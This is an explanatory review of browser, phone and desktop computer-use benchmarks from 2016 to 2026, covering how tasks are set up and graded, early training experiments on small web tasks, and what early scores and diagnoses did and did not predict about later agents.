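# What early browser and computer-use benchmarks predicted about later AI agents

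## Computer-use benchmarks and what they can predict

A computer-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that tests how well an AI system can operate ordinary software, for example by filling in a web form, renaming files or editing a spreadsheet. Researchers call such a system an agent because it takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. The agent works inside a test environment, which may be a handful of web pages, a phone or a whole virtual desktop, and a scoring rule determines whether it completed each task.

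People automated software long before they had agents. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces the work back to scripts for software testing and office routines. These scripts operated a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus a person sees. They followed a fixed order, and someone had to repair them whenever the layout changed. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform that instead gave a learning program the pixels of a screen and control of a virtual keyboard and mouse. It included 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits. Over the next ten years research groups built tests on realistic websites, then on phones and full desktops. The best agents often did badly at first, and the builders usually explained why. By late 2026 agents had improved enough that we can check which of those explanations held up.

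### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 369 tasks on a real desktop running Ubuntu Linux. One of the simplest is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please," which Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, uses as an example in its review of the benchmark.

Before the agent starts, a configuration file specifies which virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) to load, which files to copy onto it and which programs to open. In this case the agent finds a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The agent then works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a picture of the screen, and picks an action, such as clicking the thumbnail of the second-to-last slide. The environment carries out the click and sends back a new picture with that slide highlighted.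 A shift-click adds the last slide to the selection, a menu command duplicates both, and the agent checks the screen again for the copies. The loop ends when the agent issues the special action DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible, or when it reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

This arrangement is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine is in some state *s*. The agent gets an observation *o*, which shows part of that state, and chooses an action *a*. A transition function turns *s* and *a* into the next state, and at the end a reward function returns a number between 0 and 1. Partial observability causes trouble in practice because the screen does not show what a menu contains until someone opens it, or whether the file on disk matches the slides in the window.

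To grade a task, a script puts the machine into a form it can check, for instance by saving the open file, then fetches what it needs and compares it with a target. It checks only the final state, not the steps the agent took, so an agent that works sensibly but puts the copies in the wrong place fails. Even this small instruction doesn't specify the order. In a deck of five slides, the copies could go together at the end, or each could come right after its original. Epoch AI found many OSWorld instructions moderately ambiguous and concluded that scores partly measure how well an agent guesses the writer's intent. Thirty of the 369 tasks have no solution because they ask for something the software cannot do, and the agent earns credit on them only by answering FAIL.

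### What the agent sees and how it acts

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offered agents each web page in three forms, and later environments mostly use combinations of the same three. The document object model (DOM) is the browser's structured text description of the page. The accessibility tree is a shorter version that keeps the elements that matter for display and lists each one's role (such as link or button), text and a few properties. A screenshot is an image of the page as displayed.

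The choice determines how hard it is for an agent to specify where to act on the screen. In WebArena's tree, every element has a number, so an agent can click the "Add to Cart" button by choosing element 1582 from a list. An agent with only a screenshot has to work out the button's coordinates. The skill of finding the right place on the screen for an intended action is called grounding.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tested the same models on 133 iPhone tasks, with screenshots alone and with the accessibility tree added. Adding the tree raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 26% to 52%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 26% to 16%. The models given the tree could also take extra actions, such as opening an app directly, so grounding does not explain the whole gap. An agent on a customer's phone would not normally have the tree, since extracting it from iOS requires a Mac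 with Apple's developer tools.

Agents also differ in how they act. In OSWorld the model writes short pieces of Python that move the mouse, click, type or press a key combination. But a model that can write code can often skip the graphical interface. *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for agents that both click and type commands, lists 14 commands for Impress alone, including impress_duplicate_slide, which would replace most of the clicking in the slide task. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes a longer slide task in which an agent confined to menus and dialogs took about forty steps to set a background, style text and place a video, while an agent that could run code inside LibreOffice did the equivalent work and saved the file in three calls.

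Such shortcuts help some models more than others. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) let models choose at every step between using the mouse and calling one of 158 prepared tools. With the tools available, OpenAI's o3 improved from 8.3% to 20.4% of tasks when allowed 15 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet, allowed 50 steps, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3%. According to Epoch AI, an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld tasks with only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. OSWorld scores could therefore rise because agents got better at writing Python, even if they got no better at using a mouse.

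### What the scores mean

To operate a computer, a language model needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control program that turn it into an agent. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site separates general models from models trained only for computer use, and both from frameworks in which one model typically plans and another finds the place to click. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that adds typed system commands on a benchmark where the official baselines mostly have only the GUI. A score reflects the model and scaffold together, so a comparison across years that names only the models omits the scaffold's contribution. The meaning of a "step" can also vary. The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes batches in which the model returns a click, some typing and a screenshot request in one response, so a limit on responses can allow a larger number of actions.

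The success rate is the share of tasks that end in the required final state. Long tasks often also have a partial score, which is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld, has 108 long tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. Its best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

The partial score can never be lower than the full-completion score, since a completed task counts in full towards both. The gap between them depends on how the missed checkpoints are spread across tasks. Suppose each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent met each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only a quarter of the tasks (0.95 to the power of 27 is about 0.25). At the real agent's partial score of 54.8%, the same calculation gives almost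 no completed tasks. The real agent did complete some, so its misses must be concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it failed to finish, it still earned about 43% of the credit on average, but the user would be left with incomplete work, such as an unfinished expense claim.

The human baseline is the success rate of people who tried the same tasks as the agents, and it depends heavily on who those people were. For WebArena, five computer science graduate students tried 170 tasks and completed 78%. For OSWorld, computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72%, with a median time of about two minutes per task. People could score higher than either figure. Half of the WebArena students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the job incomplete, mistakes that a motivated expert might well avoid.

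A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another. This can happen below 100% because some tasks are broken. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. According to Epoch AI, a saturated OSWorld would show that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in popular open-source programs on Linux, which is narrower than being able to use a computer in general.

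### Four kinds of prediction

The claim that a benchmark "predicted" later agents combines at least four separate claims, and some can be true while others are false. For example, an environment might rank its tasks correctly by difficulty but still mislead people about when agents would complete them.

Difficulty order is the most modest of these predictions. OpenAI described Mini World of Bits as ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email client, which suggests that agents would master the button long before the email. Checking such an order requires results for each task, to see whether later agents fail where earlier ones failed. Human effort may be a poor substitute for those results, because in *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that people found easy often remained hard for agents.

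A benchmark can also point to a bottleneck, a missing skill that holds agents back, but benchmark builders have identified different ones over time. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suspected that models lacked active exploration and the ability to recover from failure. In 2024, Xie and colleagues blamed grounding and "operational knowledge", meaning familiarity with how particular programs work. In 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* treated basic GUI control as a minor issue and found that agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. These diagnoses alone don't show whether the bottleneck changed as agents improved or an early diagnosis was wrong.

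A first score is very little help in predicting how soon agents will match people. WebArena's best agent completed 14% of tasks and the students completed 78%, a gap that could take two years to close, or twenty. Predicting a date requires a series of scores or an argument about the speed of progress. The closest thing in *Universe* is an analogy with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which error rates fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI hoped for similar progress but gave no date for it.

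Another question is carry-over, or whether a score predicts performance on work outside the test. OpenAI called Mini World of Bits "an analogue to MNIST", after the collection of handwritten digits long used to test image-recognition methods, and believed that mastering it would give useful guidance for full websites. That is a claim about whether methods carry over, but someone deciding whether to hand an agent their invoices wants to know whether results do. They carried over poorly in *OSWorld 2.0*, where Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on the repaired version of the original OSWorld but 20.6% on the new tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The builders of a new benchmark have an interest in showing that the old one was too easy, though both figures come from the same model.

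### Implicit and explicit predictions

Benchmark builders seldom said when they expected agents to succeed. OpenAI wrote that solving Universe would require an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques", and Xie and colleagues wrote that the models of 2024 were far from able to serve as computer assistants. Both statements described the state of the field at the time and didn't predict how long progress would take, though readers may well have come away expecting a long wait.

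The benchmark builders' predictions were mostly implicit, often in the design of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose their websites after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories, which implies that shops, forums, code-hosting sites and content management represent ordinary web use reasonably well. Xie and colleagues started many tasks partway through, with files and windows already open, because people tend to need help at that point. A stated diagnosis gives a slightly firmer prediction. If poor grounding is what holds agents back, then better grounding should raise scores, particularly on the tasks that need it most. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to read a bold forecast into a cautious remark, so builders should be judged on what they wrote.

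Forecasters name a benchmark, a date and a score or a probability, so anyone can later check whether they were right. But faults in the benchmark also affect the forecast. XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in July 2025, and according to Epoch AI, the update changed most of the task instructions and grading functions, while people kept using the old name. A forecaster who had named a score for "OSWorld" in 2024 could then be right or wrong partly because the test had changed.

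### The main environments

The environments differ most in how much of a real computer they contain. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) added stored copies of real websites to the small synthetic pages of the year before. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) worked on web tasks such as booking flights, where one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions. Mind2Web took its tasks from 137 real websites and WebVoyager from 15, according to *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025). According to *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), OSWorld and AndroidWorld were the first to include real computer and phone operating systems.

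| Environment | Year | Setting | Type of task | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini World of Bits | 2016 | Small synthetic web pages | Clicking a given button, up to replying in a simulated email client | OpenAI |
| World of Bits | 2017 | Stored copies of real websites | Answering crowdworkers' questions by mouse and keyboard | Shi and colleagues |
| MiniWoB++ | 2018 | Small synthetic web pages | An extended set of short web tasks | Liu and colleagues |
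| WebShop | 2022 | One simulated shop | Finding and buying a product that fits a description | Xie and colleagues |
| Mind2Web | 2023 | Recorded pages from real websites | Predicting the next action in a human demonstration | Xie and colleagues |
| WebArena | 2023 | Self-hosted shop, forum, code-hosting and content-management sites | 812 tasks: finding information, navigating, changing content | Zhou and colleagues |
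| WebVoyager | 2024 | Live websites | Everyday requests on public sites | Jang and colleagues |
| WorkArena | 2024 | Business web software | Office knowledge work | Jang and colleagues |
| OSWorld | 2024 | Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine | 369 short tasks in one or several programs | Xie and colleagues |
| AndroidWorld | 2024 | Simulated Android phone | App tasks that a program checks | Jang and colleagues |
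| Windows Agent Arena | 2024 | Windows desktop | Multi-step tasks across programs and websites | *Windows Agent Arena* |
| OSWorld-MCP | 2025 | OSWorld plus 158 prepared tools | OSWorld tasks, with a choice between tools and mouse | Jia and colleagues |
| iOSWorld | 2026 | Simulated iPhone with 26 apps and one fictional owner | 133 tasks, many of which draw on the owner's personal data | Jang and colleagues |
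| OSWorld 2.0 | 2026 | Desktop plus 31 self-hosted websites | 108 long workflows, some of which change midway | *OSWorld 2.0* |

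## Training experiments in small browser environments, 2016 to 2022

Researchers built the earliest browser environments as much to train agents as to test them. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded the reward. By 2016 this had worked on many video games, where the score changes often and a program can play millions of rounds. Most web tasks have no running score, and live websites are unsuitable for training that involves millions of mistakes.

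### Universe

OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 with more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, Flash games and the browser tasks, though only a few hundred had a reward signal. Each program ran in a container, an isolated package on a local or remote machine, and the agent used it through remote-desktop software, so OpenAI could turn an existing program into an environment without access to its code. The programs ran in real time and didn't pause while an agent worked out what to do next.

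Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that learned across many domains and applied the experience to new problems. His colleague Jack Clark wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI that the strategic contest in AI was moving from static datasets to environments and computation. Both men expected general agents to come from practice in a great variety of software. Universe did not produce them, and OpenAI later deprecated the code in favour of Retro, a library of games, according to SourcePulse's *universe by openai*.

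### World of Bits

Shi and colleagues concentrated on the browser. Their World of Bits had three sets of tasks, which traded control against realism in different ways.

MiniWoB was the most controlled benchmark. It had 100 small tasks, each with a short written instruction, a page 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and a program that checked the result. The details of each task changed between attempts, so an agent could not rely on memorising where to click.

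FormWoB used real flight-booking sites. Because these sites change constantly and an agent in training might buy tickets, Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic between browser and website and replayed it offline. The agent had to fill in a search form with given airports and dates. It earned partial credit for the share of fields it got right, provided it filled in all the required ones.

For QAWoB, crowdworkers wrote questions that a person could answer on a particular website, then demonstrated how to find the answer with mouse and keyboard. Shi and colleagues discouraged questions that needed much reading. This suited an agent that worked mainly from pixels, but it excluded much of what people do on the web. It also put little emphasis on reading, a strength of the language models that would run later agents.

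Training on MiniWoB had two stages. In the first, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, the agent learned to predict what a human demonstrator would do at each moment, using about ten minutes of recorded demonstrations per task, or about 17 hours in all. In the second, reinforcement learning, the agent practised the tasks and adjusted to the rewards. The order matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already happen occasionally, so it has little effect on tasks the agent almost never completes after imitation.

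Shi and colleagues reported agents' success relative to people's. If people succeeded on 90% of attempts at a task and the agent on 45%, its human-normalized score would be 50. Random actions averaged 20.8 across the tasks, because an agent could sometimes pass many of them by luck. Imitation raised the average to 24.8 and reinforcement learning raised it to 34.8, 14 points above random actions.

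The average also hid large differences between types of task:

| Type of task | Human-normalized success |
|---|---|
| Clicking | 48.5 |
| Dragging | 34.6 |
| Mouse plus keyboard | 7.8 |
| Compound tasks | 4.3 |

Shi and colleagues counted a task as "solved" if the agent reached half the human rate, which is a generous standard. An agent that books the right flight half the time is no use to a traveller, though that result does show that the agent has partly learned the task through training.

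### What the 2017 results implied

The 2017 paper gave readers reason to expect that tasks combining several kinds of action would stay hard the longest and that typing would be much harder than clicking. It also gave them reason to expect that agents exploring at random would not find sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of a correct sequence of actions.

Typing was hard partly because rewards were sparse. An agent that presses one key at a time earns no reward until it has typed a whole word correctly. If it hasn't learned to match the words on the screen to the keys, it can't copy a password from the instruction as a person would, and has to find it by chance among about 309 million six-letter strings.

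This kind of difficulty depends heavily on which actions the agent can take. An action that means "type this word from the instruction into that box" reduces 309 million possibilities to a few. The low typing score could therefore have meant that typing was fundamentally hard for machines, or just that Shi and colleagues had chosen a demanding interface. Most research over the next few years used the easier interface.

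### Getting to the first reward

Liu and colleagues agreed that sparse rewards made learning difficult, and changed how the agent explored. They used each demonstration to derive rough plans, called workflows, rather than having the agent copy it directly. A workflow for forwarding an email might be to click an email title, click "Forward", type an address into a text box, and click "Send". This doesn't specify which email or address to use, but it rules out most of the useless actions.

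Suppose a task takes four clicks on a page with 50 elements. Random clicking finds the right sequence about once in 6.25 million attempts (50 to the power of 4). If a workflow narrows each step to five candidates, the odds improve to one in 625. The exploring agent learned which workflows tended to succeed and tried actions that fitted them, without using the page's current state. Its successful attempts then became training data for a separate neural network that could see the page and adapt to it.

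This system used 3 to 10 demonstrations per task, compared with about 200 for the 2017 agent, and did better on nearly all the tasks they shared. On some of the hardest tasks, it did better with 10 demonstrations than ordinary imitation followed by reinforcement learning did with 1,000. Liu and colleagues also recorded how the ordinary method failed. Its agent tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration ended with "Submit" while the boxes varied. Sometimes it ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

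Liu and colleagues' most realistic test was a copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile booking form, which had more than 200 page elements and needed at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent had less than a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of earning any reward. Their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 after a single demonstration, while the 2017 agent had earned 0.57 after about 80 demonstrations. On a harder version with passenger numbers and seat types, their agent earned 0.86 after ten demonstrations.

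These results supported the sparse-reward diagnosis and suggested that the obstacle was easy to overcome. But the setup made the agent's job easier. Its only actions were clicking an element and typing a string from the goal, so it never had to spell a word or aim a mouse. Of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, Liu and colleagues kept the 40 that those two actions could handle. The airline form ran on a stand-in for the real server, with the date fixed at 1 March 2017. The agent also never completed one long task, which took up to 12 steps and required performing an action on every matching post in a simulated social media feed.

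In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018), Gur, Rueckert and colleagues solved that task without human demonstrations. Their agent, QWeb, estimated the value of each possible action from the page's DOM and the instruction. They also made rewards easier to reach in several ways.

One was a curriculum, a sequence of lessons that starts easy. A program that knew the right answers filled in most of a form, and the agent only had to finish it. As training went on, the program filled in less and less, until the agent started from an empty form. Another was to reward partial progress. If Φ(s) is the share of the goal's elements that are correct in state *s*, the agent received an extra reward of

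γ × (Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)),

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. On a flight form with three fields, a correct date raises Φ by a third, so the agent gets a signal at once, without having to complete the whole form first.

Gur and colleagues tested these aids on a flight form with more than 700 airports and over 14 million possible instructions. With no aids, or only one, QWeb never succeeded. It often learned to press "Submit" immediately, because each extra step carried a small penalty and it was going to fail anyway. When they added a direct measure of word overlap between the instruction and the page, either form of curriculum raised its success rate above 90%, and the progress reward raised it to 100%. In another variation, a simple program filled in forms at random, and a second network inferred the instruction each one would satisfy. This produced practice tasks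 without a program that had the right answers, and QWeb reached 99% with them.

An agent could therefore master a long form with millions of variations, which is evidence against reading the 2017 results as proof that agents could not learn long tasks in general. The training method also shows why success on one form transferred so poorly to the rest of the web. The progress reward can be calculated only if the correct finished page is known in advance. The designer of a synthetic page knows this, but for a new request on an unfamiliar website, someone would have to work it out first, which is most of the job. QWeb also received its instruction as labelled fields (from, to, date), so it did not need to understand a sentence.

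### The large demonstration study

Liu's and Gur's groups had both looked for ways to learn from little data. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the simple 2017 method of imitation plus reinforcement learning, but used far more data. They paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks in MiniWoB++, the extended version of the suite. The recordings totaled about 6,300 hours, nearly 400 times the 2017 collection.

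CC-Net received a small image of the screen, the DOM and the instruction. It could move the mouse, press keys, or enter a string from a list the environment supplied. A single CC-Net agent trained on all 104 tasks, using imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time. Its average score matched the human average, while agents trained with only one of the two methods scored much lower.

Humphreys and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations. Adding imitation learning on a thousandth of them, about six hours' worth, did not significantly improve on reinforcement learning alone. Performance rose steadily as they used more, up to the full dataset. They concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked a large enough dataset, and that researchers had been wrong to think the standard methods inadequate.

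That conclusion challenges the pessimistic reading of the 2017 results. It implies that the method behind the low scores would have worked with enough demonstrations, at least on these tasks. But the two agents differed in more than their data. The 2017 agent worked mostly from pixels, and when Humphreys and colleagues took the DOM away from CC-Net, its performance fell by 75%. Taking away the pixels reduced performance much less. MiniWoB's DOM is unusually helpful because it describes the shapes in drawings and contains the text of the distorted-letter puzzles that people have to read by eye. Humphreys and colleagues pointed out that most software offers nothing so convenient. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between conditions mean little, but the 75% drop is large.

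The interface mattered less than one might expect. Without ready-made strings to type, CC-Net could still fill in forms because it had learned from the demonstrators to highlight text in the instruction and drag it into the box. Adding actions that operated directly on DOM elements did not improve its performance over using the mouse and keyboard alone.

### Which early difficulties lasted

Humphreys and colleagues published scores for every task alongside those of earlier agents, some of which they had to estimate from charts. Readers can use these scores to check the tasks' order of difficulty. In the selection below, a score of 1 means full success, and an average can fall slightly below zero.

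| Task | What it involves | People | 2017 agent | CC-Net, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click-dialog | Closing a dialog box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| click-scroll-list | Selecting items in a scrolling list | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| choose-date | Picking a date from a calendar | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| login-user | Entering a name and password | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| book-flight | Filling in a form and choosing a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
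| copy-paste-2 | Copying text between boxes | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| text-transform | Typing out distorted letters | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| terminal | Finding and deleting a file with typed commands | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The 2017 agent scored zero on six of these eight tasks. Five years later, scores on the same six ranged from zero to perfect. A zero doesn't show how far a task is beyond an agent's ability, so a benchmark where most scores are zero is a poor guide to what agents will learn next.

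In 2017, labels like "clicking" and "compound" were a good guide to how well agents scored on a task, with compound tasks at the bottom. By 2022 they were a poor guide. CC-Net got a perfect score, to two decimal places, on every email task, though OpenAI had once placed these tasks at the opposite end of the range from clicking a button. It did worse than people on some tasks that need only a mouse, such as the scrolling list.

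CC-Net's record on typing was more mixed. It could log in and run searches, where it could use the supplied strings. It often trailed people when it had to produce text key by key, as in text-transform and simple algebra (0.75 against 0.86). It failed the terminal task, and Humphreys and colleagues could not explain why, given that it managed other tasks with individual key presses. Most of their human participants had also needed training for that task. Writing commands and code later became one of the strengths of agents built on language models, so the terminal result was a very poor guide to how well later agents would handle typed commands.

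The early diagnosis that sparse rewards made these tasks hard to learn was the one later results supported best. Every successful system of this period avoided blind search by using workflows, partly completed forms, rewards for progress or thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The full book-flight task has over 1.9 billion possible variations, and CC-Net matched people on it only when trained with both demonstrations and rewards.

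### Why near-human scores did not produce web agents

Humphreys and colleagues thought their results suggested a formula for going beyond MiniWoB++ and "towards controlling computers, in general, as a human would". But a useful assistant did not follow shortly after the human-level average on that benchmark.

CC-Net was trained and tested on the same 104 kinds of task. The details of each attempt were new, with far too many combinations to memorise, but the agent never had to work out what an unfamiliar kind of page was for. There was some evidence of more general learning, because CC-Net needed less practice on each task when it trained on all of them together than when it trained on one at a time. This shows transfer between tasks, but it measures how fast an agent learns tasks it practises, not whether it can do tasks it has never practised, as a web assistant must.

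A computer-use agent also needs to understand what people write. CC-Net had a vocabulary of 370 words, plus 1,000 slots that all other words had to share. The MiniWoB++ instructions came from templates and corresponded exactly to what the scoring program checked. Humphreys and colleagues split the problem into understanding what a person wants and turning a stated goal into actions, and acknowledged that MiniWoB++ tested the second while hiding the complexity of the first.

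The tasks were also very short. The 2.4 million demonstrations took 6,300 hours in total, or about nine and a half seconds each on average. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) converted a large part of them for another agent, and the converted demonstrations averaged about three steps. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person roughly 600 times as long as the average demonstration. A nine-second task does little to test whether an agent can keep track of a constraint or notice a mistake it made 20 minutes earlier.

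Expanding to more tasks would have taken a lot of work, because each of the 104 tasks had its own scoring program and, on average, about 60 hours of demonstrations. Humphreys and colleagues reasonably replied that the data only has to be collected once, and that their dataset was orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. The hours needed for each new task might have fallen quickly if transfer between tasks had kept improving, but the experiment did not go far enough to show whether they would have. Language models, which got their general knowledge from a different source, later solved many MiniWoB tasks with far fewer demonstrations or none.

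### How participants later explained it

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who created the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, has since called Universe a deeply correct idea that came perhaps a decade too early. The remark appears in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview with him, and in slightly different words in a second TeamDay summary, which adds his reasons. He said the plan was to create many environments and train one general agent on all of them, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalize. His account fits the experiments of the time, though he could judge the idea "a decade too early" only once it had worked.

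The developers of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code on a virtual computer, trace their work to the same project. In an interview with three of them, released by the podcast Training Data on 22 July 2025, Casey Chu says that ChatGPT agent's lineage goes back to about 2017 and that its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2" (Sequoia Capital transcript, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*).

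When asked what had changed, Chu pointed to scale, guessing that the team had used something like 100,000 times as much compute, though he said he did not know the actual multiplier. That would mean compute doubled about every six months for eight years. His guess combines pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of general data) and reinforcement learning, which served different purposes. Chu said that a model must be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning begins, and that his team had spent two or three years getting it to understand and reason about what was on a page. His colleague Isa Fulford said the reinforcement learning was very data-efficient, using a carefully chosen set of examples that was small compared with the pretraining data.

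This supports the 2017 diagnosis and suggests how the field dealt with the problem. Imitation had lifted the World of Bits agent just four points above random actions, so it seldom succeeded at hard tasks and had few successes to reinforce. A pretrained model succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful. Researchers could tell from MiniWoB scores that agents lacked a good starting point, but not that training on text and images from outside the environment would provide one, or when.

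Schulman's other recollections make the timing look even less predictable. According to TeamDay, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have built something close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, part of the delay came from researchers not knowing what to try, and web agents might have improved years earlier. Chu's emphasis on scale suggests otherwise, but the two men were talking about different systems, and neither offered a calculation.

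At least one early difficulty, picking dates, remained in 2025. When Chu said in the interview that the new agent was much better at filling in forms, Fulford asked about date picking, and he admitted that it still needed work. "For some reason, date picking is just the hardest task," she said. The World of Bits agent had scored zero on MiniWoB's calendar task, but CC-Net matched people on it in 2022. Real websites probably remained harder because every airline and hotel seems to have built its own calendar, while MiniWoB's always works the same way.

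## Score histories on realistic web, phone and desktop tasks

In July 2022, five months after Humphreys and colleagues matched human performance on MiniWoB++, a Princeton group released *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a test that required much more reading. They copied 1.18 million Amazon products into a simulated shop and had crowdworkers write 12,087 requests. One request was for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles, good in the rain and under 90 dollars. The agent types a search, opens products, picks options such as size or colour, and buys something. It succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement, but it gets partial credit for meeting some of them.

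The best agent succeeded on 29.1% of the 500 test requests. The average worker succeeded on 50%, and the "experts" (the best seven of thirteen trained workers) on 59.6%. That is a low human baseline, and Yao and colleagues thought some workers had lacked patience.

The next four benchmarks had higher human baselines, and agents mostly started further below them. *VisualWebArena* (2024) added web tasks that depend on pictures, such as adding a shirt like the one in a picture to a wish list. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) used 116 tasks across 20 phone apps and randomly varied the names, dates and numbers so that agents could not memorise solutions.

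| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | First best score | People | Latest confirmed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | July 2022 | 12,087 (500 for testing) | 29.1% | 59.6% | 79.4% (October 2026) |
| WebArena | July 2023 | 812 | 14.4% | 78.2% | 53.0% (2024) |
| VisualWebArena | January 2024 | 910 | 16.4% | 88.7% | Not confirmed |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | 12.2% | 72.4% | 90.2% (July 2026) |
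| AndroidWorld | May 2024 | 116 | 30.6% | 80.0% | Not confirmed |

### Later scores on web and phone tasks

By mid-2025, small models trained in WebShop's simulated shop had outperformed the benchmark's experts. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose success rate on both training and validation tasks rose from 37% to over 85% during training. That may have left little room for improvement, because Yao and colleagues had calculated that a perfect shopper who used the experts' final search terms and tried every product and option they returned would have scored 87.8%.

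Scores published since then are a little lower, but they were measured under different settings. *TAPO* (2026) reports 77.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports 79.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 2025 experiment allowed 50 steps per purchase, while *Depth Before Breadth*, which still used WebShop as a test in November 2026, allows 15.

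Much larger models that had not trained in the shop did far worse. In *ARLArena* (2026), GPT-5.2 succeeded on 26.6% of requests, compared with 76.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained in the shop. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 17.2% for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. Both larger models scored below the best result from 2022.

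GPT-5.2 probably did poorly because it ran out of steps without buying anything, rather than because it understood shopping requests less well than the language models of 2022. Most wrong purchases still meet some of the requirements and earn partial credit, so the 2022 agent with the highest average credit earned 62.4 points out of 100 while fully succeeding on 28.7% of requests. GPT-5.2's average credit was exactly equal to its success rate, which means its failed attempts earned nothing. *ARLArena* also found that untrained agents often failed by clicking through page after page of results. Training in the shop teaches an agent when to stop looking, which is a useful skill but much narrower than using the web.

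Changing the scaffold produced large gains on WebArena with the same model. *WebOperator* (2025) compares published agents, including one built on GPT-4 that completed 15.0% of the tasks and another, AWM, that completed 35.5% with the same model. ScribeAgent, listed with GPT-4o, reached 53.0% in 2024, still well short of the 78.2% that humans completed.

Agents probably did better than that in 2025. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reports that the prototypes AI companies released in 2024 and 2025 completed between 60.76% and 97.4% of tasks on OSWorld, WebArena, AndroidWorld and WebVoyager. The lower figure matches OSWorld's top score from summer 2025, so scores on the other three were presumably higher. But Steelman Labs does not say which score belongs to which benchmark, so this range doesn't show whether agents had outperformed people on WebArena or AndroidWorld.

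### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld has a much fuller record. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, with the date, step limit and number of runs for each. Steel's separate leaderboard consists mostly of developers' own scores.

| Date | Agent | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Text description of the screen, 15 steps | Xie and colleagues |
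| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% | Developer's score; 32.6% with 50 steps | Steel |
| *28 July 2025* | *Change of version* | | | |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Could run code, 150 steps | Yutori |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Developer's average of four runs, 100 steps | Steel |
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3% | Developer's score, after training on OSWorld's virtual machines | Steel |
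| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Best of ten attempts | Yutori |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Screen, mouse and keyboard only; two runs | Yutori |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Developer's average, revised scaffold | Steel |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Could run code, one run | Yutori |
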